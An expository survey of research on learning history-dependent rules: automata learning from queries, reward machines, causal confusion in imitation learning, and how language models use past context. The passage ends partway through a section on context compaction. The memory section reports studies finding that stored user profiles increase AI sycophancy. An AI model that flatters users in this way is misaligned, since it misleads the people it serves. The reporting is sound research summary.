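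## Learning what to remember from answers, demonstrations and rewards

People who can't write down a rule about the past can often still say whether a particular history, meaning a sequence of events, was acceptable. In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that uses such answers to build the smallest automaton for a rule. A program called the learner asks two kinds of question of a teacher who knows the rule (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023, *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*). A membership question asks for the verdict on one history. An equivalence question asks whether a proposed automaton is right. If it is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample, a history that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

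### L* on the confirmation rule

The learner keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each entry is the verdict on that history followed by that continuation. The learner treats histories with identical rows as equivalent until it finds evidence that they differ, so the distinct rows approximate the Myhill–Nerode classes.

Suppose the teacher's confirmation rule is that a confirmation stays in force until the person revokes it. At first the only column is the empty continuation. The learner asks about the empty history and each single event, and finds that only "delete" is unacceptable. It then asks about a deletion followed by each event, and finds that none repairs the violation. After these seven questions it proposes an automaton with two states, "fine" and "broken", in which every deletion breaks the rule.

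The teacher answers with the counterexample "confirm, delete", which is acceptable. The learner adds this history and its first step, "confirm", to the table. The rows for "nothing yet" and "confirm" are still identical, but a deletion is unacceptable after the first and acceptable after the second. The learner therefore adds "delete" as a column, so the two rows now differ.

| History | Acceptable so far | Acceptable if a deletion follows |
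|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Yes | No |
| Confirm | Yes | Yes |
| Delete | No | No |
| Confirm, delete | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm, revoke | Yes | No |

The full table has 13 rows but only three patterns, one for each of the classes "not authorised", "authorised" and "violated". The teacher accepts the new automaton after judging 22 histories and inspecting two automata in total. In general, the number of membership questions grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and event types and the length of the counterexamples.

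### Using rewards as answers

*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) uses the environment as the teacher, extending a method from *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020). The agent knows how its actions change the world but not how rewards depend on the past. It learns a Mealy machine, an automaton that, like a reward machine, outputs a reward for each event.

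To answer a membership question, the agent must produce the sequence of events and record the rewards. Its actions sometimes fail, so it computes the policy that produces the sequence in the fewest steps on average, and starts again when something goes wrong. To answer an equivalence question, it acts according to its current machine until a reward contradicts the machine. If the machine predicts a lower average reward than a domain expert thinks achievable, the agent instead acts at random until it finds a counterexample.

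Rens and colleagues prove that if the average reward the expert specifies is achievable, the agent eventually learns a machine that predicts at least that average. When the agent acts on this machine, it either earns the predicted average or finds another counterexample. The machine may still be wrong about histories the agent never encounters.

In one test, a robot had to ask people in two offices whether they wanted mail or a doughnut, and bring each person the right item. Learning this task took 6,060 membership questions on average. Two simpler tasks took 835 and 850 questions. The machine learned for the office task was smaller than the one the researchers had written, because theirs contained two pairs of equivalent states.

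Learning from rewards can be dangerous because the agent has to carry out histories that a person could safely judge from a description. In the confirmation example, ten of the 22 histories contain a deletion without permission. Rens and colleagues assume that the agent can reset the world at any time, and leave safe learning to future work.

### Questions that a non-expert can answer

Equivalence questions are also a problem when the teacher is a person, since someone who can't write the rule probably can't check an automaton either. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, replace these questions with more judgments of single histories. Their learner lists all temporal formulas up to a certain size that agree with the answers so far. It then picks two and computes a history on which they disagree. The teacher's verdict on that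 history eliminates at least one of the two, and often many others. If no such history exists, the two formulas mean the same thing and the learner discards one.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The learner at one point guessed that a delivery only had to come sometime after each pickup. The teacher refuted this guess by rejecting the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver". The learner found the rule after 16 judgments when given a plain-language hint that a delivery should follow a pickup, and after 20 without the hint.

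When the learner compared every remaining formula, it always found the right rule for each of the 36 rules tested. It started with ten labelled histories and up to 5.1 million candidate formulas, and needed 6.2 more answers on average. When it asked only about histories that could occur in a known environment, the average was 2.5. The learner is guaranteed to find the rule only if the rule is among the formulas it searches. In all of these tests, a program acted as the teacher.

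### What demonstrations reveal

An agent can also infer what to remember by watching an expert. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, April 2026) shows how to do this without observing any rewards, event labels or reward machine states. The method requires a model of the environment and the probability that the expert chooses each action after each history, up to some length. It also assumes that the expert acts optimally for the unknown reward, apart from a fixed preference for some randomness.

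If two histories end in the same state of the world but the expert acts differently after them, the expert's memory must differ between them. Shehab and colleagues collect all such pairs and represent the memory as a state machine. They then use a logic solver to find every way of labelling the world's states and connecting the machine's states so that the two histories in each pair lead to different machine states.

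They call two labelled reward machines policy-equivalent in a given environment if optimal behaviour is the same under both after every history. A minimal machine is one with the fewest states among those that are policy-equivalent. If the world has S states and the machine at most u, pairs of histories up to length

S × u²

contain all the information that longer ones could add. To see why, run the true machine and a candidate side by side in the world. Together they have at most S × u² combined states, so a longer history must repeat one of these, and cutting out the loop changes neither machine's final state.

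In one experiment, a robot patrolled four areas of a 16-cell grid in a fixed order, which requires four machine states. The bound on history length is 256 steps, but histories of nine steps were enough. The solver found 36 machines that differed only in the names of their states and labels. Finding them took 414 million pairs of histories, which filled about 25 gigabytes.

An active version checks only the pairs of histories that about half of a sample of candidate machines would distinguish against the expert's behaviour. With histories of up to 13 steps, it used 292,000 pairs and took about half as much computing time as the full method. In a warehouse task with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, the full method again recovered the correct machine, in 12 versions that differ only in how its parts are named. Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation, since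 in practice the expert's probabilities would have to be estimated from limited data.

### Different machines behind the same behaviour

Policy-equivalent machines can differ in more than names. For example, two different machines could specify the rewards for the mail program that disables its delete button until the person confirms. One has a single state and gives a point for every deletion. The other has two states, and gives a point for each deletion with permission but subtracts ten for each one without. Nobody can delete without permission in this program, so both machines give the same rewards after every possible history, and an expert would behave identically under either.

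The minimal machine has a single state, so it cannot record whether permission was given. If a designer installs it in a program whose delete button always works, the assistant will delete messages without permission. More demonstrations in the first program could not have revealed this problem, because unauthorised deletion is impossible there. The designer needs demonstrations in a program where it is possible, or must ask people about histories that the first program rules out. Roy and Huang's method has the same weakness when its questions cover only histories that can occur in a known environment.

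### Learning from comparisons

People may find it easier to say which of two histories is better than to score each one. Hsiung and colleagues adapt L* to such comparisons. Their table starts with an unknown value in each entry, and each comparison shows that two unknowns are equal or that one is larger. The learner merges equal unknowns and can then look for identical rows as before. The method still needs equivalence questions, and when the learner proposes a wrong automaton, the teacher must give both a counterexample and its correct value. If the teacher is consistent, the method needs only a polynomial number of questions to find the smallest automaton.

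In October 2025, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, used an automaton as the source of the comparisons. It tracks how many subgoals the agent has completed in the right order, and each course of events gets the score

a × (subgoals completed) − b × (distance to the next subgoal),

where a is much larger than b. Only the ranking matters. A reward model learns to give the higher-ranked course a higher total, and the agent trains on that model. In six simulated tasks, such as collecting a key, a sword and a shield before fighting a dragon, these agents mostly matched or beat agents trained on reward machines and hand-written rewards.

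Alinejad and colleagues tested a second score, which adds up the values an earlier agent had learned for each transition of the automaton. Over 200 trajectories in the dragon task, this score correlated at 0.87 with the reward earned and at 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed.

No person made any of the comparisons in these experiments, so they test whether a learner can recover a rule the researchers already had, not whether it can recover a person's objective. The agent and the reward model also receive the automaton's current state as input, so neither has to discover what to remember. If the automaton leaves out something people care about, so do the comparisons.

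### When more data cannot settle the question

*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, October 2026) gives the exact conditions under which no amount of logged data can tell two given models of a history-dependent world apart. In one example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery, on the grounds that lateness persists. The records contain many shipments on the route and many late deliveries, but no shipment sent just after a late one, so they can't show whether lateness does persist.

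An agent that visits every memory state may still be unable to tell which of two models is correct. In a small maze, the agent first sees a cue, "left" or "right", and can then wait or run. In one model, running reveals the cue again, while in the other it gives a random result. Waiting gives a random result in both. An agent that always waits is in each of the two cue states half the time, but its records are equally probable under both models, so someone who starts out thinking the models equally likely must still think so after a million records.

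Murjani and Patel's test runs the two models side by side and visits every pair of states that the agent's usual actions can reach. Data from those actions can distinguish the models if, and only if, they predict different observations for one of the actions in at least one of these pairs. The test agreed with exhaustive checking on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. If the designer allows further actions, the same search finds the shortest experiment that would distinguish the models.

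An earlier method for learning from such records is guaranteed to work only if the records can distinguish the world's memory states. That assumption failed in three of the four test environments, and adding the missing experiment made it hold in all three.

Random exploration may not find that experiment. In another test, the agent had to walk down a corridor and then take one particular action. The table shows the typical odds in favour of the correct model, starting from even odds.

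| Steps in the experiment | 5 random runs | 25 random runs | 5 designed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 to 1 | 300 million to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 2,700 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 6 | 2.5 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 8 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

In the four smaller environments, random exploration did about as well as the designed experiments. The test also requires two candidate models to compare, so a designer can't use it to discover a possibility that nobody has thought of.

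### When the reward does not teach the memory

Even when the right experiences are available, a neural network may not learn to remember what it needs. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (August 2026) studied this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, using five kinds of network with memory and one without. They trained each combination of network and reward ten times.

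In one task, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start but leaves the path unchanged, so it can succeed by remembering its wrong steps. The table shows success rates for two networks, the older GRU and the newer RetNet. The exploration bonus is an extra reward for observations unlike those earlier in the episode.

| Reward | GRU | RetNet | GRU with bonus | RetNet with bonus |
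|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point at the goal | 14% | 16% | 18% | 56% |
| Also a small penalty for each wrong step | 0% | 0% | 17% | 55% |
| Also 0.1 points for each step along the path | 31% | 75% | 18% | 61% |
| Also small points for returning to known cells | 3% | 7% | 18% | 55% |

The networks receive the last two rewards about equally often, but only points for progress along the path helped the networks without a bonus. The penalty doesn't change the best policy, yet it led all the networks to stay on known safe cells and never reach the goal.

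A reward machine for the first reward needs only one state, because the goal is visible and reaching it always earns the point. The agent still has to remember the path there. Even with a perfectly learned reward machine, a designer would therefore not know everything the agent must remember.

In a second task, the agent had to find a cue and remember one bit until it reached a junction. Without the bonus, GRU and RetNet chose correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. With it, both succeeded in over 90% of trials. In a third task, the agent saw ten symbols and had to repeat them in reverse. The bonus made little difference, because the agent saw every symbol whatever it did. GRU succeeded about 90% of the time and RetNet never did. Malegaonkar and colleagues measured only success, so their results don't show what the networks stored.

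### Whether people can supply the answers

A person could answer the 16 or 22 questions in the small examples above, but probably not 6,060. The number of questions also depends on how the learner represents the rule. If the person can approve each of ten messages separately, the automaton has 1,025 states, and L* needs at least one row for each. If the learner is given the fact that the same rule applies to every message, it can learn the three-state version once and copy it for each message.

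A language model can answer some of the questions instead. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) used one to judge short sequences of events in Minecraft against instructions such as "sleep at night". The resulting automata found diamonds and obeyed that instruction in all five trials, while four versions of agents that write their own code never did both in the same trial. But an automaton learned this way captures the language model's interpretation of the instruction. People supplied counterexamples only in some demonstrations separate from this comparison.

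People also make mistakes when they answer questions. In a user study of questions about computer programs, *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) found that participants made errors when they had to write out the correct output, but were usually right when they chose from a list. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023) simulated a teacher who sometimes answers wrongly, and the learner needed more questions as the error rate rose.

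A single mistake by the teacher can make the learned rule wrong. If the teacher in the confirmation example wrongly accepts "confirm, revoke, delete", L* adds a fourth state, and the assistant ignores any revocation right after a new confirmation. The teacher may not notice this when inspecting the automaton. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) raises the question of whether such errors persist. Asking again will probably correct a random slip, but not a misjudgment that the person makes every time.

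People may make errors of the second kind when they judge long histories. The students in the cold-water experiment gave little weight to how long the pain lasted, and people judging a long record of an assistant's work might likewise overlook how often something happened. None of these learning methods has been tested on people's judgments of long histories, so short questions are safer where they can distinguish between the candidate rules.

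### Events without a symbol

All the question-based methods describe histories in a fixed vocabulary of events. Suppose the email assistant's vocabulary has one symbol for "confirm", but the person accepts only confirmations sent from their own account. Two histories that differ only in whether the person or a stranger sent the confirmation then look identical to the learner, so no automaton over these symbols can treat them differently, however many questions the learner asks.

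If the person watches full recordings, they will sometimes give different verdicts on histories that look the same to the learner, which shows that the learner's observations are missing something relevant. But if the question reads only "confirm, delete", they will probably imagine a genuine confirmation and say yes every time. Their answers will then be consistent, and the learner will end up with an automaton that lets strangers authorise deletions.

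Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in their system, which selects a few symbols for each task from a list of 1,429. If it leaves out a needed symbol, a failure during the task may reveal the omission, and the system then adds symbols and learns again. But if the behaviour passes the available checks anyway, the symbol stays missing. If the list lacks the symbol, the system can't express the rule. Shehab and colleagues avoid a fixed vocabulary by learning the labels from the states, but their method still can't label an event that leaves no trace in the recorded states.

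## Experiments in which a longer history makes behaviour worse

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy a demonstrator, called the expert, without using a reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a neural network learns from recordings to predict the expert's action at each step. A learner could in principle ignore extra history, but agents given more of it have often predicted the expert's actions more accurately and still behaved worse when acting themselves.

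### Better predictions, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on and largely ignores pedestrians. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives better.

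Past positions and actions can mislead a network in the same way as the light. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which two networks of the same design learned from overhead images in a realistic driving game. One also received the car's past positions.

| Input | Error in predicting the expert | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
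| Images and past positions | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

The collision counts varied widely between runs, but all three measures of driving point the same way.

De Haan and colleagues then ran controlled experiments on two simple control tasks and three Atari video games. They added the expert's previous action to the network's input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Networks with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or failed completely. In Pong, these networks predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings more accurately but scored fewer points when they played.

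### Copying the previous action

Suppose a 100-step recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 50 steps, then driving for 50 after the light turns green. A rule that repeats the previous action predicts 98 of the last 99 actions correctly and misses only the step where the car starts. An agent that follows this rule on the road never starts, because its own previous action is always to brake.

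Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions change rarely and the network can infer the previous action from its input, as it often can from two consecutive images.

Even a network that receives only the present observation can have this problem if that observation reflects past actions. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network to drive a simulated car from single images and the car's current speed. In the training recordings, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped at the next step. The network therefore learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and the car stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

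Wen and colleagues measured how much cloned agents repeated their own past actions when controlling six simulated robots. They removed velocities from the observations, so the agent needed at least two frames to tell how it was moving. They trained a separate small network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its errors were between about 3 and 39 times smaller on the cloned agents' actions than on the expert's, so the clones repeated themselves far more than the expert. The tasks with the most excess repetition tended to have the lowest scores relative to the expert. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some running robots never started to move.

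The table shows average scores. In the fourth column, training discouraged the network from storing the previous action. In the fifth, the expert answered 1,000 questions about situations the agent had reached, or 500,000 for the humanoid.

| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, previous action suppressed | Expert answers questions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
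| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The second frame raised the average score in five of the six tasks. It supplied the missing velocities but also introduced a shortcut that cancelled much of the benefit.

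### Why more recordings may not help

The link between one action and the next is a real regularity in the expert's behaviour, so extra data will not expose it as a coincidence. In a million recordings like the one above, repeating the previous action is still right 98 times out of 99.

A network that reads the traffic light can get all 99 right. Training therefore favours reading the light, but only by about one percentage point of accuracy, and the light may be a few pixels in a large image. If the light isn't visible in the image, repeating the previous action may be the best prediction available, however many recordings there are.

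In tests by Codevilla and colleagues, driving performance sometimes fell as they added recordings. They point out that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so common situations accumulate in the data much faster than rare ones.

Checking predictions on recordings held back from training doesn't reveal the problem either, because the shortcut works on them too. In the hopper task, one version of Wen and colleagues' method had about ten times the prediction error of the ordinary two-frame network on unseen recordings, but earned more than twice the score. A designer who chose the history length by prediction error would have chosen the worse agent.

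### Whether the problem is about causes

De Haan and colleagues call the fault causal misidentification, because the network treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. They describe the previous situation and action as a confounder, something that influences both the network's current input and the expert's current action.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, disagree. They argue that a confounder misleads only if it is hidden, and that the network in these experiments could observe every relevant variable. They blame covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and in use, which the agent's own actions cause. If the agent wrongly brakes once, its next input shows that it just braked, which makes it more likely to wrongly brake again.

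Their account builds on an older bound. Suppose a clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations in the recordings. Over T steps, the expected number of disagreements can be as high as

T²ε,

because one early mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations in which every later action is wrong. If the expert also labels the situations that the agent itself reaches, and the agent errs in a fraction ε of those, the number is about

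Tε.

For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, the first bound allows all 1,000 actions to be wrong and the second allows one. The standard method for collecting such labels is DAgger, which repeatedly runs the agent, asks the expert what to do in the situations the agent reached, and retrains the agent.

Both accounts predict that the stopped car will stay stopped and that DAgger should help, so DAgger's success doesn't settle the dispute. Their predictions differ most when the network receives all the information the expert used. Spencer and colleagues then expect ordinary cloning to succeed, even with the previous action left in the input, if the network is flexible enough and the recordings cover every relevant situation. On seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each, cloning usually came within the expert's margin of error. On the hopper task with full observations, for instance,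 cloning scored 3,258 and the expert scored 3,554. But Spencer and colleagues consider these tasks too easy to reproduce the failures seen in real driving, and they accept that a truly hidden cause would ruin a clone even with unlimited data.

### When the agent treats its own actions as the expert's

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, explain how a hidden cause produces copying. In their simplest task, one of five buttons is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one, but the learner has to work it out from the history of its presses and the noisy "right" or "wrong" signal that follows each press.

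In the expert's recordings, the presses themselves are good evidence, since the expert usually presses the correct button. A clone therefore learns to form its belief about each button c as

belief(c) ∝ P(c) × Π P(signalᵢ | pressᵢ, c) × Π P(expert makes pressᵢ | c).

The last product is right for the expert's history but wrong for the clone's own, because the clone pressed without knowing the answer.

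Suppose the expert presses the correct button 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, and the signal is inaccurate 30% of the time. The clone presses a button at random and receives "wrong". The probability that its button is correct should fall from 20% to about 10%. But the clone also treats the press as if the expert had made it, and an expert is 36 times as likely to press a button when it is correct (90%) as when it is incorrect (2.5%). The signal "wrong" is only 2.3 times as likely when the button is incorrect (70%) as when it is correct (30%). The clone's estimate that its button is correct therefore rises to about 79%, and it will probably press the same button again.

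In simulations, clones of this kind often pressed their first choice for all 2,000 steps and were right in one episode out of five. A learner that left out the last product matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information. Small changes in the reliability of the expert or the signal could switch a clone from success to failure. Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in two running tasks with a hidden target speed. Five steps of history lowered clones' average reward but caused no sharp drop for agents trained with DAgger.

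This brings the two accounts closer together, because the hidden cause makes the history worth using and the agent's actions then change what that history means.

### Hidden causes that the expert cannot see either

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden causes that the experts knew about from those they didn't. In its example, an agent learns to set airline ticket prices from past prices. The experts knew about seasonal events that the records omit. Fluctuating operating costs also affected prices, but the experts didn't know those costs when they set their profit margins.

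The agent should use the history to infer the season. It should not learn to imitate the effect of the costs, which appears in the recorded prices as noise:

recorded action = expert's intended action + noise.

Ordinary cloning confuses the two, because recent history carries traces of the noise as well as of the season. Shao and colleagues assume that noise from k or more steps ago is independent of the noise now. They then look for a policy π whose errors are unrelated to the older part of the history:

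E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

Here aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ is the full history. The older history hₜ₋ₖ helps predict the current situation but contains no information about the current noise, so it can be used to separate the expert's intention from the noise. The policy may still use the full history.

Their method did better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks. But it needs an estimate of k, and the older history becomes less useful as k grows. It also assumes that the noise is added to the intended action. More recordings of the same kind could not replace these assumptions, and this is the strongest point on de Haan's side of the dispute.

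### A shortcut built into the training target

In the robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues write that the problem remains a hazard whether researchers call it causal confusion or covariate shift, and that each known case has needed its own fix.

Their case concerns a small network that corrects a large robot model. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over, and the small network learns the difference

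correction = person's action − model's planned action.

If the small network is shown the planned action, it can cancel that action by copying it with the sign reversed, which leaves it to predict the person's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that this learning problem has exactly the same solutions as predicting the whole action directly, for any set of recordings.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correcting network that received only the size of the planned movement, not the planned action itself, raised success to 95.0%. When the network received the planned action as an input, success fell to 40.0%, and the gripper often hovered over the target making small movements until time ran out.

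The paper says that no amount of data removes this shortcut, but the theorem shows only that the small network always has the harder problem, not that it must fail. With enough recordings and a large enough network, predicting the person's whole action could work well. The failure occurred with a small network and few takeovers, which fits Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on limited data and limited models. The planned action is also part of the present input, not the past, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about long histories.

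### Robots that need their history

A robot that searches drawers for a key has to remember which ones it has opened. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested four such tasks on a real two-armed robot. They compared three inputs: the current view alone, evenly spaced past images, and a few key frames. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, picked out the key frames by checking for events such as "a drawer is open and its inside is visible".

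| Task | Current view | Past images | Past images, also trained to predict past actions | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replace one mug with another | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Take apart and rebuild a puzzle | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14% | 13% | 32% | 54% |

With only the current view, the robot repeatedly opened the same drawer or stopped after one handful. With the past images, it sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty hand, as if replaying a demonstration.

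Mark and colleagues blame demonstrations that cover too few of the possible histories. In a simulated task where a robot had to enter a seven-digit password, they also trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which it needed to remember. Its reports became more accurate on unseen demonstrations, but on its own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to count in a way that worked only on histories like the expert's.

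In the mug task, extra demonstrations at first lowered the success of the robot given past images, but with enough demonstrations it matched the robot given key frames. This supports Spencer and colleagues for cases where the recordings vary enough and reveal everything relevant.

### Comparing the remedies

Hiding the previous action needs no new data, but the designer must know which part of the input is misleading, and hiding it can also remove useful information. Wen and colleagues therefore suppress only information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one. They report little improvement so far when the agent learns from images.

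Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, took nearly the opposite approach. They studied diffusion policies, a newer kind of robot controller that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. These policies used past actions too little, and their behaviour was less consistent over time than the expert's. Training them to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones raised average success on four real-world tasks to about 70%. Policies without history reached 15%, and those with history but without the extra training almost always failed at three of the four tasks.

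The two remedies suit different situations. Reconstructing past actions helps when those actions show how far the task has progressed, as in replacing a mug. It did not improve the drawer search in Mark and colleagues' tests, where the arm pulls back in the same way after finding an empty drawer and after failing to grasp a key.

Using only key frames shrinks the history to a few events, so many different runs look alike to the network. But a person has to say which events matter, and the detector that finds them makes mistakes. In the mug task, success was 60% with detected key frames and 70% with perfect ones.

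Asking the expert about situations the agent has reached is the most general remedy, because it shows the network what to do after its own mistakes. It also requires a lot of work from the expert, and can be dangerous if the agent must first reach a bad situation. De Haan and colleagues reduce the number of questions by training one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then testing which subset works. In two control tasks, this testing took either a few dozen trial runs or fewer expert questions than DAgger. Guo and colleagues gave people two hours to correct a robot inserting plugs into sockets. Retraining the whole model on those corrections raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, while their small correcting network raised it to 53%.

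When rewards are learned from comparisons, the expert can also give reasons for their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The reason "because it is large" shows that size matters rather than colour, which the choices alone don't show. Adding reasons made the learned rewards up to 1.5 times as accurate when the colours changed. A person could tell an email assistant that they approved a deletion because they had confirmed it, not because it was afternoon.

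### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model in a long conversation also receives its own earlier output as input. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and had them look up some words at each turn and add their numbers to a running total. They rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at a later turn. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

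The models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. This also happened with larger models, but mostly not with models that reasoned before answering. Swamy and colleagues' analysis suggests one possible explanation, which is that a model trained to continue text may treat a record full of mistakes as evidence that the writer makes mistakes, even though the writer is the model itself. The experiment does not establish that this is the cause.

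Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, divided instructions into pieces and gave models one piece per turn. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the complete instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into one message removed most of this loss, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then kept building on it. The comparison changes both when the information arrives and whether the model sees its own earlier answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of seeing those answers.

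Reasoning did not help here, and the two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. These models date from early 2025, so the size of the loss may differ in current ones.

A record of past failures can also improve a model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues controlled a simulated robot with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which they could not retrain. Each time a person took control from the model, the researchers added to the next prompt what the model had tried to do and where the person took over and handed back control. Each kind of failure mostly stopped after two or three of these takeovers. Success rose from 94.8% to 99.6% on one task and from 0% to 50% on another. This record also contained errors, but each came with a correction.

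### Memories of the user

Assistants increasingly store facts about their users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without this context. A stored profile of the user usually increased sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Synthetic conversations also increased it in some models, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. This second increase is hard to defend as personalisation because the synthetic conversations contained nothing about the user.

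*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models with stored memories. In the median model, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life intruded in 53% of the cases designed to detect this. The median failure rate was 97% on cases designed to detect sycophancy. Newer models still had these problems as of early 2026, but because the test cases were designed to expose problems with memory, the rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

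### When the past is good evidence

Using old or personal information is not the same as spurious conditioning, because a user's past is often a reason to act differently now. An assistant that remembers a user is vegetarian should recommend different restaurants. In Swamy and colleagues' button task, an agent that ignored the history could do no better than guess.

A fact can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. A user's profession may affect how an assistant should explain a medical study, but not whether the study supports its conclusion. Similarly, if a person has approved the deletion of every newsletter for a year, their email assistant has good evidence that they will want the next one deleted, and can put newsletters at the top of its suggestions. But because the person asked it to delete nothing until they confirm, it should still wait for them to confirm, even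 if it predicts that they will.

### Changing only the irrelevant part

A designer can test for spurious conditioning directly. Divide the history into a part r that should affect the action and a part x that should not. Then replace x with a different value x′, keep r and everything else fixed, and compare the agent's action probabilities:

D = ½ Σₐ |P(a | r, x) − P(a | r, x′)|.

D is 0 if the change has no effect and 1 if the agent never chooses the same action in both cases. Suppose the email assistant has no confirmation and can only delete a message or wait. If it deletes the message in 2% of runs when the recorded time is morning and 31% when it is afternoon, D is 0.29. Language models choose partly at random, so the designer needs repeated runs with the same history to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

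Sinha and colleagues' experiment has this form, because past errors in the total do not change how to add the next numbers. So does de Haan and colleagues' imagined experiment, in which they switch the brake light on by hand and the clone brakes in response to the light, which the driver ignores.

A test that replaces an agent's history needs a realistic replacement, because simply deleting the history can mislead. In *WorldToken* (2026), 50 robot policies trained with ten steps of history all did worse when given only one or two. Yet policies trained from the start with short histories recovered much of the lost performance. The drop after deletion therefore measures how much the trained policies relied on the history, which may be more than the task required.

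An agent that always does the same thing passes the test, so the designer should also change r and check that the action changes. The email assistant should delete when it has a confirmation and wait when it doesn't, whatever the hour. The tests should include combinations that were rare in training, such as a confirmation in the morning. They should also include histories that the agent produced itself, because the password robot would have passed a test that used only the expert's recordings.

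Someone still has to decide what belongs in x. For example, if the user has told the assistant to tidy the inbox only after lunch, the time of day belongs in r, and the assistant would be wrong to ignore it.

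## What language-model agents lose when they summarise their own past

Too much history can make an agent behave worse, but shortening it also has risks. Language-model agents have to shorten their history during long tasks to stay within the model's context window, which is the limit on its input, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Leading models have windows of 100,000 to a million tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), and an agent that works for several hours can exceed that.

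### How compaction works

The program that runs the agent carries out compaction in three steps:

1. It counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction when they reach a set share of the window. This share is usually 90–95%, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
2. It sends the history to a language model, usually the agent's own, and asks for a summary. A general prompt published by Anthropic asks for whatever would help the agent continue, such as the current state and next steps. Another, known as the Pi prompt, asks for seven sections, including one for constraints and preferences.
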